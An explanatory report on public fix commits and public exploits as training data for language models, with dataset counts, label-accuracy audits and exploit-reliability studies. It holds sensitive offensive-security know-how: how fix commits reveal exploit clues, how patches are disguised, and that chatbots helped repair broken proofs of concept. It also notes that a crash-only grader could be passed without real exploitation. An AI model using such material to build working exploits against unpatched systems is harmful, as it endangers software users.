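# Public Fix Commits and Public Exploits as Training Data for Language Models

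## What fix commits and exploits record, and how a model learns from them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. When somebody finds one, the maintainers may change the source code to remove it, and if the project is open source, anyone can read that change. A researcher or an attacker may also publish an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Large language models learn mostly from public text and code, so they can learn from both. Fixes are plentiful and fairly regular in form, while exploits are scarcer and often do not work. If models learn in proportion to what they read, they ought to be better at repairing software than at attacking it.

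### The vocabulary

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug with no effect on security should not get an entry. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, give each vulnerability a number and publish a short record. They should assign the number whether or not a fix exists. The record must include at least one affected product, the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description and a link to a public reference. It need not include a fix or an exploit, and the code for these is held elsewhere.

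The Program recommends classifying the type of flaw with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of standard categories. A CWE number identifies a recurring kind of programming mistake, rather than one flaw in a particular product as a CVE number does. For example, MITRE's *CWE-120* covers copying input into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) without checking the input's size.

Programmers keep source code in version-control systems, usually Git, which record each change as a commit. A commit shows the files before and after the change, along with the author's message about it. A fix commit removes a vulnerability. *CVEfixes* (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021) describes a tool that collects fix commits automatically. The tool reads the CVE records in the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST maintains, and discards every record without a link to a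 fix. It then copies each linked repository and extracts both versions of the changed files and functions, with the CWE category attached. The tool misses any fix that nobody linked to its CVE record. Just under a fifth of the links pointed to servers the tool does not cover, so it misses those fixes too.

The terms for attack code are less precise. A proof of concept is published code or input meant to show that a vulnerability is real; it may only crash the program, or it may not work at all. A working exploit uses the vulnerability to achieve a security effect on a stated target, such as running the attacker's own program. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for severity, once distinguished the two. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* preserves the older wording, in which proof-of-concept code may need substantial modification by a skilled attacker and "functional" code works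 in most situations where the vulnerability exists. The current version of the scoring system has no separate level for functional code. If exploit code is public and nobody knows of attacks or ready-made attack tools, the vulnerability is labeled "Proof-of-Concept", so anyone who counts exploits by that label will count code that crashes a test program together with code that takes over a server.

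Public exploit archives mix the two as well. The best known are Exploit-DB, an open database of exploit code, and the modules of Metasploit, an open-source toolkit for testing defences. For *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) took their reference exploits from Exploit-DB. They had to filter and clean them first, because public exploit snippets often lack part of their logic or the details needed to run them.

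### A missing length check

Suppose a program reads image files, each containing a caption preceded by a number giving the caption's length. The program reserves 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies as many bytes as the number specifies. Ordinary captions are short, so nothing goes wrong for years. But if the number is 500, the program writes past the end of the reserved space and over whatever lies next in memory. This is a textbook case of CWE-120. The fix adds one comparison before the copy, so that the program rejects the file if the length exceeds 64.

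A reader of that commit can see the exact line where the flaw was. The new line adds the missing check, which makes clear both the cause and the correct behaviour, which is to refuse captions that are too long. The reader also gets a partial clue about an attack, because the dangerous length must be above 64.

A hint like this leaves out much of what an exploit needs. The commit does not contain an input that reaches the faulty line. The program may check the file's header, a checksum and the image's dimensions before it gets to the caption, so whoever writes the exploit has to construct a file that passes all of those checks. The commit also does not show the layout of memory. What lies just after the 64 bytes depends on the compiler, its settings and what the program did beforehand, and overwriting unused space achieves nothing. The exploit must also work on the victim's particular build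 and operating system, while the commit only changes source code at one point in the project's history. Finally, modern systems shuffle memory addresses, place guard values next to buffers and confine risky programs in sandboxes, and a reader cannot tell from the commit which of these protections a given machine has switched on.

A proof of concept that crashes the program supplies an input that reaches the flaw, usually in a known version. A working exploit must also handle memory layout and defences, at least for its one target. Neither necessarily shows which line of source code was wrong or what the program should have done, so someone who learned only from exploits would also have gaps in their knowledge.

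Developers leave some information out of fix commits on purpose. Mozilla's *Security Bug Approval Process* tells Firefox developers not to mention in code comments that a change fixes a security problem. If a sensitive patch has to go through public test servers, Mozilla's *Fixing Security Bugs* suggests bundling it with unrelated work in the same area or presenting it as a performance improvement. Test cases can contain the input that triggers the flaw, so Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle* has developers publish them after the fix has shipped, usually by a few weeks. A repository may therefore contain both the fix and the triggering input, but in different commits. A collector who searches for commit messages that mention security could miss the fix.

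The details a fix commit omits matter less if a reader can work them out. Mozilla used to regard disguising patches as an effective defence. Under its current policy, it considers AI tools able to analyse most potential fixes without human help, find the cause and the trigger, and in many cases develop a proof of concept that demonstrates control. Mozilla gives no success rate for this judgement, but it has acted on it by cutting back its approval procedure and relying on shipping fixes quickly. If the judgement is right, a fix commit already contains much of what a capable reader needs to start on an exploit, and the two kinds of record are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

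### The stages of training

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program shows the model text, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable, over trillions of tokens. The model learns whatever patterns improve its predictions, so nobody needs to label a text as a fix or an exploit.

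Terms vary for the stages after pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that developers use "midtraining" without an agreed definition, and offers a working one. Pretraining uses a massive and varied body of text. Post-training uses a target dataset that is often orders of magnitude smaller and usually narrower in topic. Mid-training falls between them in order and size, and mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the specialised data as a warm-up for later tasks. Real training recipes have more steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, covers, in order, pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning on worked examples, tuning on preferences and reinforcement learning.

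Fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. People or another model may write the answers. When a model writes them, the method is called distillation. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks needs no worked answers. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model this way, using only prompts whose answers a program can check unambiguously. The developers therefore didn't have to train a second model as a judge, whose errors could have overwhelmed the learning signal.

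Fix commits and exploits can both enter training at any of these stages. In pretraining, they appear as plain text among repaired source files, security advisories, blog posts and exploit scripts. In mid-training, a developer can raise the share of whichever seems useful. Fine-tuning needs pairs. Fix commits can supply flawed code with its repair, and public exploits can supply a vulnerability's description with an exploit for it.

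In reinforcement learning, a collection of fix commits can help a model practise exploitation even if it contains no exploits, so each skill does not depend on a single kind of record. The model needs a flawed program to attack and a reliable way to tell whether the attack succeeded. The version before the fix serves as the target, and the version after it serves as the control. CyberGym, a test of AI agents that Chen and colleagues describe, uses this method and counts an input as a success if, under a tool that detects memory errors, it crashes the old version but not the patched one. Because this check confirms only a crash, a model could pass it every time without ever dealing with memory layout or an active defence.

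### Snapshots and histories

All of this assumes that the training data shows a fix as a change to earlier code. Often it does not, because many collections of training code contain snapshots of files without their change history.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how The Stack v2, a large open dataset of this kind, was built. Its source was Software Heritage, an archive that held 2 billion commits by February 2023, according to *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023). Although the archive included commit histories, Lozhkov and colleagues extracted only the latest revision of each GitHub repository's main branch. They then grouped nearly identical files and kept one from each group. Two versions of the image reader that differ by a single comparison would almost certainly fall into the same group. The resulting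 training data would contain a program that checks its caption length, with nothing to indicate that the check was once missing.

A model might instead be trained on the program without the check, because programmers copy code between projects and the copies often miss later repairs. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) matched the dataset's files against a near-complete record of public version histories. In the smaller, more heavily cleaned edition, it found 19,944 file versions, about one in 4,400, that a later commit citing a CVE number had changed. This count includes some files that weren't vulnerable, because it treats every file in such a commit as vulnerable. It also misses fixes whose messages cite no CVE, which is how Mozilla's guidance says to write them. Most of the repairs were already old, since the median date of the commits that updated files in the dataset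 was June 2020, years before it was compiled.

The Stack v2 includes some code changes in the form of pull requests, which are proposals to merge an edit into a project. Lozhkov and colleagues displayed each as a set of differences with a few surrounding lines. These make up 19.5 billion of the 913 billion tokens prepared for their largest model, or about 2 per cent. They kept only requests that reviewers had approved or merged, and took a small sample from the busiest repositories. The pull request data omits fixes that maintainers commit directly.

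CommitPack, the dataset introduced in *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023), takes the opposite approach. It contains 4 terabytes of commits, each with the file before and after the change and the author's message. It leaves out commits that touch more than one file, which excludes many real security repairs. From the rest, the researchers filtered a small set whose messages read like instructions, and about a fifth of its Python portion consisted of bug fixes. They then fine-tuned StarCoder, an earlier open coding model, on a sample of these commits together with ordinary dialogues. Its success rate at repairing faulty functions on the first attempt rose from 13.4 to 27.0 per cent, averaged over six programming languages. Dialogues alone, or dialogues with other kinds of coding examples, improved repair much less. This is decent evidence that before-and-after pairs teach repair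 in a way that other code examples do not, but the researchers tested the model on ordinary bugs they had planted by hand, so the result is little evidence about vulnerabilities.

Snapshots preserve exploits better than fixes. An exploit is often a single self-contained file, which a snapshot can keep whole, whereas a fix is the difference between two versions, which a snapshot does not record. A count of public fix commits will therefore overstate how many examples of repair a snapshot-trained model was trained on. Other filters can exclude exploits. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded code under copyleft licences, which require derived works to stay open, and Chen and colleagues obtained Exploit-DB under one of these, the GPL-2. The same rule also excludes the Linux kernel and its long record of security fixes, so it removes fixes as well as exploits. Unlicensed files were allowed to stay,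 so a copy of an exploit in a personal repository could still be included.

Outsiders cannot inspect any of this for the strongest models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that the companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose how they developed them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model saw a given fix as a pair, as a finished file or not at all. Researchers can still count the public records, change the training data of smaller models and test the large ones from outside. The data imbalance is the difference in quantity, quality and coverage between public fix commits and public working exploits. The questions are how much this imbalance explains the gap between models' skill at repairing flaws and their skill at exploiting them, and how cheaply somebody could close that gap with specialised data.

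## How many vulnerability fixes are public, and how good the records are

Researchers collect fix commits mainly to train and test programs that detect vulnerabilities. One careful collection covers 624 vulnerabilities, while the broadest count is 84,435 commits. Most of the difference comes from how hard the collectors looked for a commit to match each vulnerability and what they counted as a fix, and less of it from the collections' different dates.

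### From a CVE record to a labelled pair

Most collectors follow much the same steps as CVEfixes. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) did so in *Beyond the Diff* to build VulSpot, a dataset that updates automatically every month. They searched all 404,454 records in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for reference links tagged as patches. Only 30,773 CVEs, under 8 per cent, had such a link to a commit on GitHub or on the Linux kernel's own server. They then copied the changed files from before and after each commit, and dropped commits that touch more than 300 files and copies of kernel fixes whose originals they already had.

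A parser then split the files into functions, the named blocks that make up a program, and matched each old function with its new version. If the fix changed a function, the old version counts as vulnerable and the new one as safe. Unchanged functions in the same files also count as safe. After filtering and removing exact copies, Ouchebara and Dupont had 503,332 functions from 24,257 CVEs, with 28,334 of the functions labeled vulnerable. They grade each label by how directly the commit or the CVE description points to that function, but nobody in this process runs or reads the old code to check that it was flawed.

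The changes are usually small. In the C and C++ part of VulSpot, the median fix deletes, alters or adds two statements in a function. For about a third of the vulnerable functions, the fix only adds code, as with the missing length check in the image reader. Some collectors mark the deleted or altered lines as the location of the flaw, but these fixes have no such lines. Ouchebara and Dupont instead mark the existing statement that the new code protects, which would be the copy in the image reader.

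### The counts

Following links takes little work but misses many fixes. For *A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software*, Ponta, Plate and colleagues (2019) collected fixes by hand at the software company SAP, which needed to know about flaws in the open-source Java projects it uses. For about four years they monitored the NVD and more than 50 project websites, and searched the project's repository for the fix whenever somebody disclosed a vulnerability. They found 1,282 commits that fix 624 vulnerabilities in 205 projects. They estimate that over 70 per cent of these vulnerabilities had no link to a source repository on their NVD page, so a program that only follows NVD links would have missed most of them.

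*MoreFixes* (Akhoundali, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) automated part of this search. When a CVE record did not link directly to a commit, the researchers tried to identify the repository from the record's other links or from the name of the affected product or package. A scoring tool then ranked the commits made around the time of the CVE. For instance, a commit gets 64 points if its message names the CVE number and 8 if it changes a file that the advisory mentions. The researchers read 712 candidates, found that most of those scoring 65 or more belonged to their CVE, and kept only commits with at least that score. This extra searching supplied about half of the finished dataset. The researchers estimate that about 2 per cent of all commits in the dataset are unrelated to their assigned CVE.

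Researchers can also find fixes without the CVE catalogue by searching commit messages directly. In *JavaVFC*, Bui, Tun and colleagues (2024) searched three years of commits in 34,321 Java projects for phrases such as "SQL injection". Three annotators read samples of the initial results, and only about 40 per cent were real security fixes. After two revisions of the search terms, 71.5 per cent were. The annotators confirmed 784 fixes by hand, and the final search terms produced 16,837 candidates. If the 71.5 per cent rate holds for those, about 12,000 are real.

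*On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) provides the broadest count. It combines the NVD with OSV, a database of advisories from package collections and operating systems such as Debian and Android. About a tenth of the records in each database linked to a patch, and together those links led to 84,435 different commits.

| Collection | Coverage | Vulnerabilities | Fix commits | Source |
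|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Java, to January 2019 | 624 | 1,282 | Ponta and colleagues |
| Big-Vul | C and C++, 2002 to 2019 | 3,754 | 4,432 | Akhoundali and colleagues |
| CVEfixes, first release | to June 2021 | 5,365 | 5,495 | Bhandari and colleagues |
| MoreFixes | to January 2024 | 26,617 | 31,883 | Akhoundali and colleagues |
| JavaVFC, confirmed by hand | Java, February 2021 to February 2024 | – | 784 | Bui and colleagues |
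| JavaVFC, keyword search | Java, February 2021 to February 2024 | – | 16,837 | Bui and colleagues |
| OSV and NVD combined | to December 2025 | 65,535 | 84,435 | Islam and Zacchiroli |
| VulSpot | to October 2026 | 24,257 | – | Ouchebara and Dupont |

The 84,435 commits include many duplicates, because developers often apply one fix to several supported versions of a program (backporting), and each application is a new commit. When Islam and Zacchiroli retrieved the commit messages, 29,367 repeated another message word for word. Excluding these repeats, and a few thousand commits missing from the archive, left 51,328. This count may be slightly low, since unrelated fixes can share a message as short as "fix overflow", but about 50,000 is a reasonable figure for the distinct fixes that public advisories pointed to at the end of 2025.

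The number of public fixes on record is growing. When Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2022) reran their collection tool for a new release of the *CVEfixes Dataset*, they collected 7,798 commits, up from 5,495 fourteen months earlier. The release by Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2024), which covers CVEs up to July of that year, has 12,107 commits for 11,873 CVEs in 272 CWE categories. It still has less than half as many CVEs as MoreFixes, even though MoreFixes stops six months earlier, so the search method affects the count here more than the cutoff date does.

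Zhang and Chen (2026) mention in *VulValidate* that CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST responded in April 2026 by prioritising the riskiest records when it adds detail to the NVD. If fewer records get a patch tag as a result, collectors who rely on those tags will find a smaller share of the fixes.

### What the collections miss

These collections can include only software with public source code. A closed commercial product may have hundreds of CVE numbers, all of them fixed, but outsiders can't see the commits. This explains some of the nine in ten records without a patch link, but not all of them, because the SAP vulnerabilities were all in open-source projects and most of those lacked a link too.

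The records are better for serious flaws in open packages. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) started from 1,200 advisories of high or critical severity for packages in PyPI, the main Python package index, and could verify a fix commit on GitHub for 696 (58 per cent).

Some fixes never get an advisory. Of the 624 vulnerabilities in the SAP set, 29 had no CVE number, and another 46 had a number but no NVD entry yet. Ponta and colleagues only knew about these because they read the projects' own websites. Developers also commit some fixes without saying that they fix a vulnerability, sometimes by policy, as Mozilla's guidance on disguising patches shows. It is hard to tell how common this is because an unflagged fix looks like any other commit. Islam and Zacchiroli checked whether commit messages name the vulnerability, its type or its severity, and found that most contain too little information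 to help someone decide which patches are urgent. Messages have also become less informative over time.

Even when a CVE exists, its fix is hard to find without a link. For *Favia*, a system that uses an AI agent to identify fixes, Storhaug, Sun and Li (2026) gathered 17,293 CVEs with 23,303 known fix commits and mixed in millions of other commits from the same repositories. PatchFinder, a leading tool for ranking candidates, placed only 48 per cent of the true fixes among its top ten. It had the CVE description to work from, which is missing for a silent fix.

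Even fixes that are later announced are public for a time before the announcement. *PatchSeeker* (2025) reports that in one earlier dataset, 91.2 per cent of fixes were made in the year before the NVD published the vulnerability. In its own data, an affected repository had an average of 6,621 other commits during that year. A copy of a repository made between a fix and its announcement will therefore contain a security fix that no public record identifies yet.

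None of this matters much for pretraining as long as the training data preserves the change, because pretraining needs no labels. It matters more for fine-tuning, because someone has to select the examples first and can't include a fix that nobody can find.

### A few large projects

A few projects supply a large part of the record. Bhandari and colleagues found that the Linux kernel accounted for 1,029 of the 5,495 commits in the first release of CVEfixes, and the ten projects with the most commits accounted for almost a third. *Investigating Vulnerability-Fixing Commits* (Almeida and Andrade, 2025) found that Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, had the most vulnerabilities in another dataset. In the keyword-based Java collection, the repositories with the most commits are modified copies of Android. Six of them supply 18.2 per cent of the commits, so many of the same fixes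 must appear several times.

Linux has since become far more dominant. In February 2024 the kernel project gained the authority to assign its own CVE numbers, and it has assigned thousands a year since. Ouchebara and Dupont find that 75.1 per cent of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in VulSpot now come from the kernel, as do 42.3 per cent of those across all 21 languages. A second version of the dataset caps the recent kernel entries, which lowers the kernel's share of C and C++ functions to 29.7 per cent but cuts the number of vulnerable functions by almost two thirds.

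The types of flaw in a dataset depend on which programming languages it covers. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run code in a visitor's browser, is the largest category in both CVEfixes and MoreFixes. Memory errors dominate in datasets limited to C and C++. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), commonly used datasets lean heavily towards C and C++, so studies of vulnerability data often deal mainly with memory errors.

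### Wrong labels

The usual labeling procedure assumes that every function changed by a fix was vulnerable. Zhang and Chen trace one case where this assumption fails. A commit in zstd, a compression library from Facebook, is the listed fix for a 2019 CVE, and Big-Vul labels all four functions it changes as vulnerable. The commit only adds calls that write debugging messages to three of them, but it adds a missing check on the size of a buffer to the fourth. Zhang and Chen's system ran both versions of the fourth function with a suitable input. The old version wrote one byte past the end of the buffer, and the fixed version returned an error. The CVE was also miscategorized as a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, when the test found a buffer overflow.

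Cases like this are common. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets by the share of functions labelled vulnerable that human readers agreed were vulnerable. The share was 25 per cent for Big-Vul, 51.7 per cent for CVEfixes and 60 per cent for DiverseVul, another C and C++ set. These three figures come from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's creators. Many of the wrongly labelled functions had changed only to stay consistent with the real fix, or for unrelated reasons such as spacing. In others, the flaw was spread over several functions, so no single one contained it. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that between 20 and 71 per cent of labels were inaccurate in the real-world datasets it checked.

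In those audits, people read small samples, typically 50 to 100 functions per dataset. Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to check all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three datasets by running code. For each label, the agent tried to rebuild the program as it was before the fix, find an input that triggers the flaw, and run that input on the versions before and after the fix. This took about 20 minutes per function, and the whole audit cost $60,000. In Big-Vul, the agent confirmed 40.5 per cent of the labels and rejected 43.4 per cent, leaving the rest undecided or untested. In DiverseVul, it confirmed 55.7 per cent and rejected 10.6 per cent. Two of the researchers reviewed 581 of the cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, and agreed with at least 90 per cent of them in every group.

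The audits measure slightly different things. Zhang and Chen count a label as confirmed if the function has any real defect, even one unrelated to the CVE, which is probably part of why their figure for Big-Vul is higher than 25 per cent. Human reviewers also disagree. Two earlier teams happened to assess the same 70 Big-Vul functions and agreed on 77 per cent of them. Still, Zhang and Chen's agent confirmed fewer than half of Big-Vul's labels, and detection studies have relied on the dataset for years.

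Stricter selection makes labels more accurate but datasets smaller. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by keeping a function only if its commit changed no other function or the CVE description pointed to it. In their own checks, these two rules were 86 and 92 per cent accurate, and Zhang and Chen's agent later confirmed 92.2 per cent of PrimeVul's labels. But the rules discard many functions that really are vulnerable, leaving PrimeVul with 6,968. SVEN, which researchers labelled by hand, is 94 per cent accurate but has only 803 vulnerable functions, in nine CWE categories.

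The error rate that Akhoundali and colleagues report for MoreFixes is lower, at 2 per cent, because they measured something easier, whether the commit belongs to the CVE. A collector can find the right commit nearly every time and still mislabel half the functions in it. Which error matters depends on the training. If a model is trained on whole commits as text, its data includes the real repair, along with debugging calls and new tests. If a developer fine-tunes a model on single functions from Big-Vul, each paired with its "repaired" version, at least four in ten of those pairs show an edit that repairs nothing in that function. Bhandari and colleagues also warn that even a correctly listed fix may leave part of the flaw for a later commit to repair. In the SAP set, one vulnerability has 23 commits, though some of those may be backports.

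### Repeated code

Duplicates inflate the counts further. Some come from backporting. When Ponta and colleagues removed identical changes from their 1,282 commits, 862 remained. Other duplicates come from copying whole files between projects. *R+R* (2025) found 1,593 duplicates among the 6,776 training examples for VulRepair, a repair model.

Copies of the same function sometimes have opposite labels, so a model trained on them would get contradictory examples. Zhang and Chen pooled Big-Vul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul and, ignoring comments and spacing, found 25,807 different functions labeled vulnerable. About one in ten of these also appeared in the pooled data labeled safe.

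Copies also make models look better than they are, because a model can recognise a test example it saw in training. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9 per cent of the vulnerable functions in the test portion of CVEfixes were exact copies of training examples, as were 12.7 per cent in Big-Vul. Near-copies are a bigger problem. When Ouchebara and Dupont split VulSpot's C and C++ functions at random, as many studies do, 57 per cent of the vulnerable test functions had a close match in the training portion, usually the function's own repaired version.

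### Ordinary bug fixes

Labelled security fixes are a tiny share of developers' commits. *Multi-Granularity Detector for Vulnerability Fixes* (2023) used 1,436 security fixes from Java projects and 839,682 other commits from the same projects. For Python, the figures were 885 and 722,291. Most of the other commits add features, update documentation or tidy code, but many will be repairs.

Bhandari and colleagues cite a direct count of ordinary bug fixes, a dataset of 70,000 bug-fixing reports from 55 Apache Software Foundation projects over ten years. That is more than the roughly 50,000 distinct security fixes that Islam and Zacchiroli could trace across all of open source. The comparison is inexact, because a report is not a commit and some of the bugs will have been security flaws.

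A model can learn the same thing from many of these ordinary fixes as from a security fix. A programmer who adds a length check because the program crashed on a customer's file makes the same edit as one who adds it because of a CVE. The fine-tuning experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, which used general commits, supports this. The number of labelled security fixes therefore underestimates how much public material a model can learn repair from.

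The distinction between security fixes and ordinary bug fixes also changes over time. The Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024, and Linux has since gained thousands of CVEs a year. Many of those fixes would presumably have been merged as ordinary bug fixes before then. Kernel developers probably wrote much the same patches in both periods, so a count based on CVE numbers shows a surge in security fixes even though the code available for training may have changed very little.

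## How many exploits are public, and how the two records compare

Counts of public exploits vary even more than counts of fixes. About one CVE in 40 has a public exploit by the strictest recent count, and about one in four by the loosest. The people counting disagree about what qualifies as an exploit and where to look for one. More CVEs have a public exploit by the looser definitions than appear in MoreFixes, one of the largest datasets of fixes, so it isn't obvious that exploits are scarcer than fixes.

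### Rival counts

The strictest count is in *Why Early Visibility Matters* by Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software. Tenable found publicly disclosed exploit code for 1,665 of the 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025, or 2.6 per cent. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar figure for an earlier period. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, searched two common archives and found exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs over six years, or 4.2 per cent.

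The loosest count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells exploits and data about them. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) counts 14,422 exploits for 10,480 CVEs with 2025 numbers. Those CVEs are 26 per cent of the 40,085 numbered that year, or 22 per cent of the 48,174 published that year, some of which had older numbers. The share is ten times higher than Tenable's, although the periods overlap. One reason is that VulnCheck counts "exploit details" as well as code. It also draws on more than 500 sources, and it found nearly three quarters of the exploits through advisories from the organisations that assign CVE numbers.

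University researchers Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*. They gathered 470,921 reports from 13 platforms, covering 49,667 of the 234,982 CVEs on record in July 2024, or 21.1 per cent.

EIP's *Latest Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits*, an undated page from an online tracker that merges several archives, lists exploits for 53,828 of 347,594 CVEs, or 15.5 per cent. The percentage is approximate because the listing includes some old entries without CVE numbers. EIP's *Exploit Database* lists 151,878 exploits in total, but many of these are prose write-ups, including 20 of the 25 entries on one page.

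| Counter | Kind of organisation | What it counted | CVEs with an exploit | CVEs checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable | Vendor | Publicly disclosed exploit code | 1,665 | 63,862 | 2.6% |
| Householder and colleagues | Mostly university | Code in two archives | 3,164 | 75,807 | 4.2% |
| EIP | Online tracker | Code and write-ups from merged sources | 53,828 | 347,594 | 15.5% |
| Dang and colleagues | University | Reports on 13 platforms | 49,667 | 234,982 | 21.1% |
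| Condon and colleagues | Vendor | Code or exploit details, 2025 CVEs | 10,480 | 40,085 | 26.1% |

Even for a single archive, Exploit-DB, counts of the entries that match a CVE differ widely. *The State of Exploit Development* (2020), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 of 45,450 entries, about a quarter. *Aligning Core Aspects*, by Wang, Dang and colleagues (2025), matched 26,517 entries, covering 24,309 CVEs. The archive had hardly grown by 2024, when Dang and colleagues found 45,784 entries. Either thousands of old entries had gained CVE numbers since Unit 42's count, or Unit 42 missed many that were already there. Exploits often lack CVE numbers at first because they tend to come out early. Unit 42 found that 80 per cent of the exploits it could match had appeared before their CVE was published, so many of their authors may have had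 no number to cite.

Exploit-DB's growth has slowed. It held 36,184 exploits in August 2017, according to *Classifying Web Exploits with Topic Modeling* (Ruohonen, 2017), so it gained about 9,000 in the next three years and only a few hundred in the four after that. Some of this slowdown may come from differences in what each count included, but exploit authors were also moving to GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT*, a post by another vendor, dates GitHub's rise as a source of exploits to 2021. In a study of malicious exploit repositories, Yadmani (2025) collected 92,602 GitHub repositories that were presented as proofs of concept, whereas Dang and colleagues had taken only 5,444 reports from GitHub.

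According to Empirical Security, the usual way to find exploits on GitHub is to search for repositories that mention a CVE number. Some of these repositories contain working attacks, but others contain scanners, reading lists or malware.

### Comparing exploits with fixes

MoreFixes covers 26,617 CVEs up to January 2024. Six months later, Dang and colleagues found some kind of proof of concept for almost twice as many. Islam and Zacchiroli's broader search found linked patches for 65,535 vulnerabilities by the end of 2025, slightly more than the number for which either EIP or Dang and colleagues found exploits. Counted by known vulnerabilities with at least one entry, the public records of fixes and exploits are about the same size.

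This comparison is biased against fixes because it includes exploits for closed-source products such as Windows and iOS, whose fix commits aren't public. In open-source software, nearly every repaired flaw has a public fix commit, even if no collector has linked the commit to the flaw's CVE.

Far fewer of these flaws have public exploits. Dang and colleagues found that, across the ten open-source products with the most CVEs, an average of 19.7 per cent of a product's CVEs had a proof of concept. If that rate held for MoreFixes, about 5,200 of its 26,617 CVEs would have one, which suggests that open-source software has about five repaired vulnerabilities for every one with a public proof of concept. Under Tenable's stricter definition, the ratio would be nearer 40 to one. Both ratios are rough because coverage varies enormously between products. A proper comparison would match the two lists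 CVE by CVE.

The ratio also depends on how reliable an exploit must be to count. Metasploit modules are among the most dependable public exploits. EIP's *Building Exploit Intel from Scratch* describes them as peer-reviewed, tested in different environments and maintained by a community. Dang and colleagues counted 2,101 of them in July 2024, about one for every 24 of the roughly 50,000 distinct fixes in public advisories. Some of the modules attack closed-source products.

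Recent figures are lower still. Condon and colleagues call an exploit weaponised if it is full-featured and works repeatedly across platforms and versions of the target. They tracked 417 new weaponised exploits in 2025, for CVEs of any year. About 70 per cent were private or commercial, which leaves roughly 125 that anyone could read, nearly all of them in Metasploit. More than 98 per cent of all the exploits they tracked that year were proofs of concept.

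Exploit counts omit related material that might teach some of the same skills, just as counts of security fixes omit ordinary bug fixes. More than half of the 470,921 reports that Dang and colleagues gathered came from the public bug trackers of Red Hat, a Linux company, and the PHP programming language. Users report all sorts of faults there, and many explain how to make the program fail. Only 18.5 per cent of the 470,921 reports carried a CVE number. From the rest, a model could learn how to construct an input that reaches a faulty line, which is a large part of writing a proof of concept. It would learn much less about turning a crash into control of a machine, because someone reporting an ordinary bug has no reason to try that.

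### How many exploits work

Few researchers have run a broad sample of public exploits to see how many work. Dang and colleagues picked 150 CVEs at random from those with at least one report. The CVEs cover 32 types of flaw and date from 2003 to 2024. Two groups of security researchers each tried to reproduce all 150, at first using only the information in the reports.

They succeeded with 42 of the 150 CVEs, or 28 per cent. They then drew on their own knowledge, other people's reports and chatbots, and got another 76 to work. The remaining 32 never worked. Reports that included code worked more often than those that gave only steps. Those with code worked at once for 34 of 83 CVEs and eventually for 79. Those with only steps worked at once for 8 of 67 and eventually for 39.

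If the sample is representative, about 14,000 of the 49,667 CVEs had a proof of concept that worked as published, and about 39,000 had one that skilled people could get working. A proof of concept counted as working if it triggered the vulnerability, so these figures are an upper limit on the number of CVEs with a working exploit.

Language models did much of the repair work, which makes the repairs relevant to training. In 27 of the 76 cases, the researchers combined reports from several sources. In the other 49, a chatbot filled in a missing detail, diagnosed an error or rewrote the exploit for a current system. They used versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than today's. A broken entry is therefore still useful to a reader who can fill in the gaps, and a capable model may learn more from the archives than you would expect from the 28 per cent figure.

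Many of the missing details concern the target. Dang and colleagues used a program to check the reports for standard details, and it found the software version in 82 per cent, the platform in 72 per cent and the steps to follow in 58 per cent. Wang and colleagues did a similar check on four archives and found that every report lacked at least one of eight details.

Checks like these can underrate good exploits. Metasploit modules scored zero for steps and 0.1 per cent for software version, probably because the toolkit runs the module for the user and the program looked for this information in prose. The rarest detail is a description of what should happen if the exploit succeeds, which the program found in under 1 per cent of reports. A developer who wanted to use these exploits for reinforcement learning with automatic checks would have to write most of those checks from scratch.

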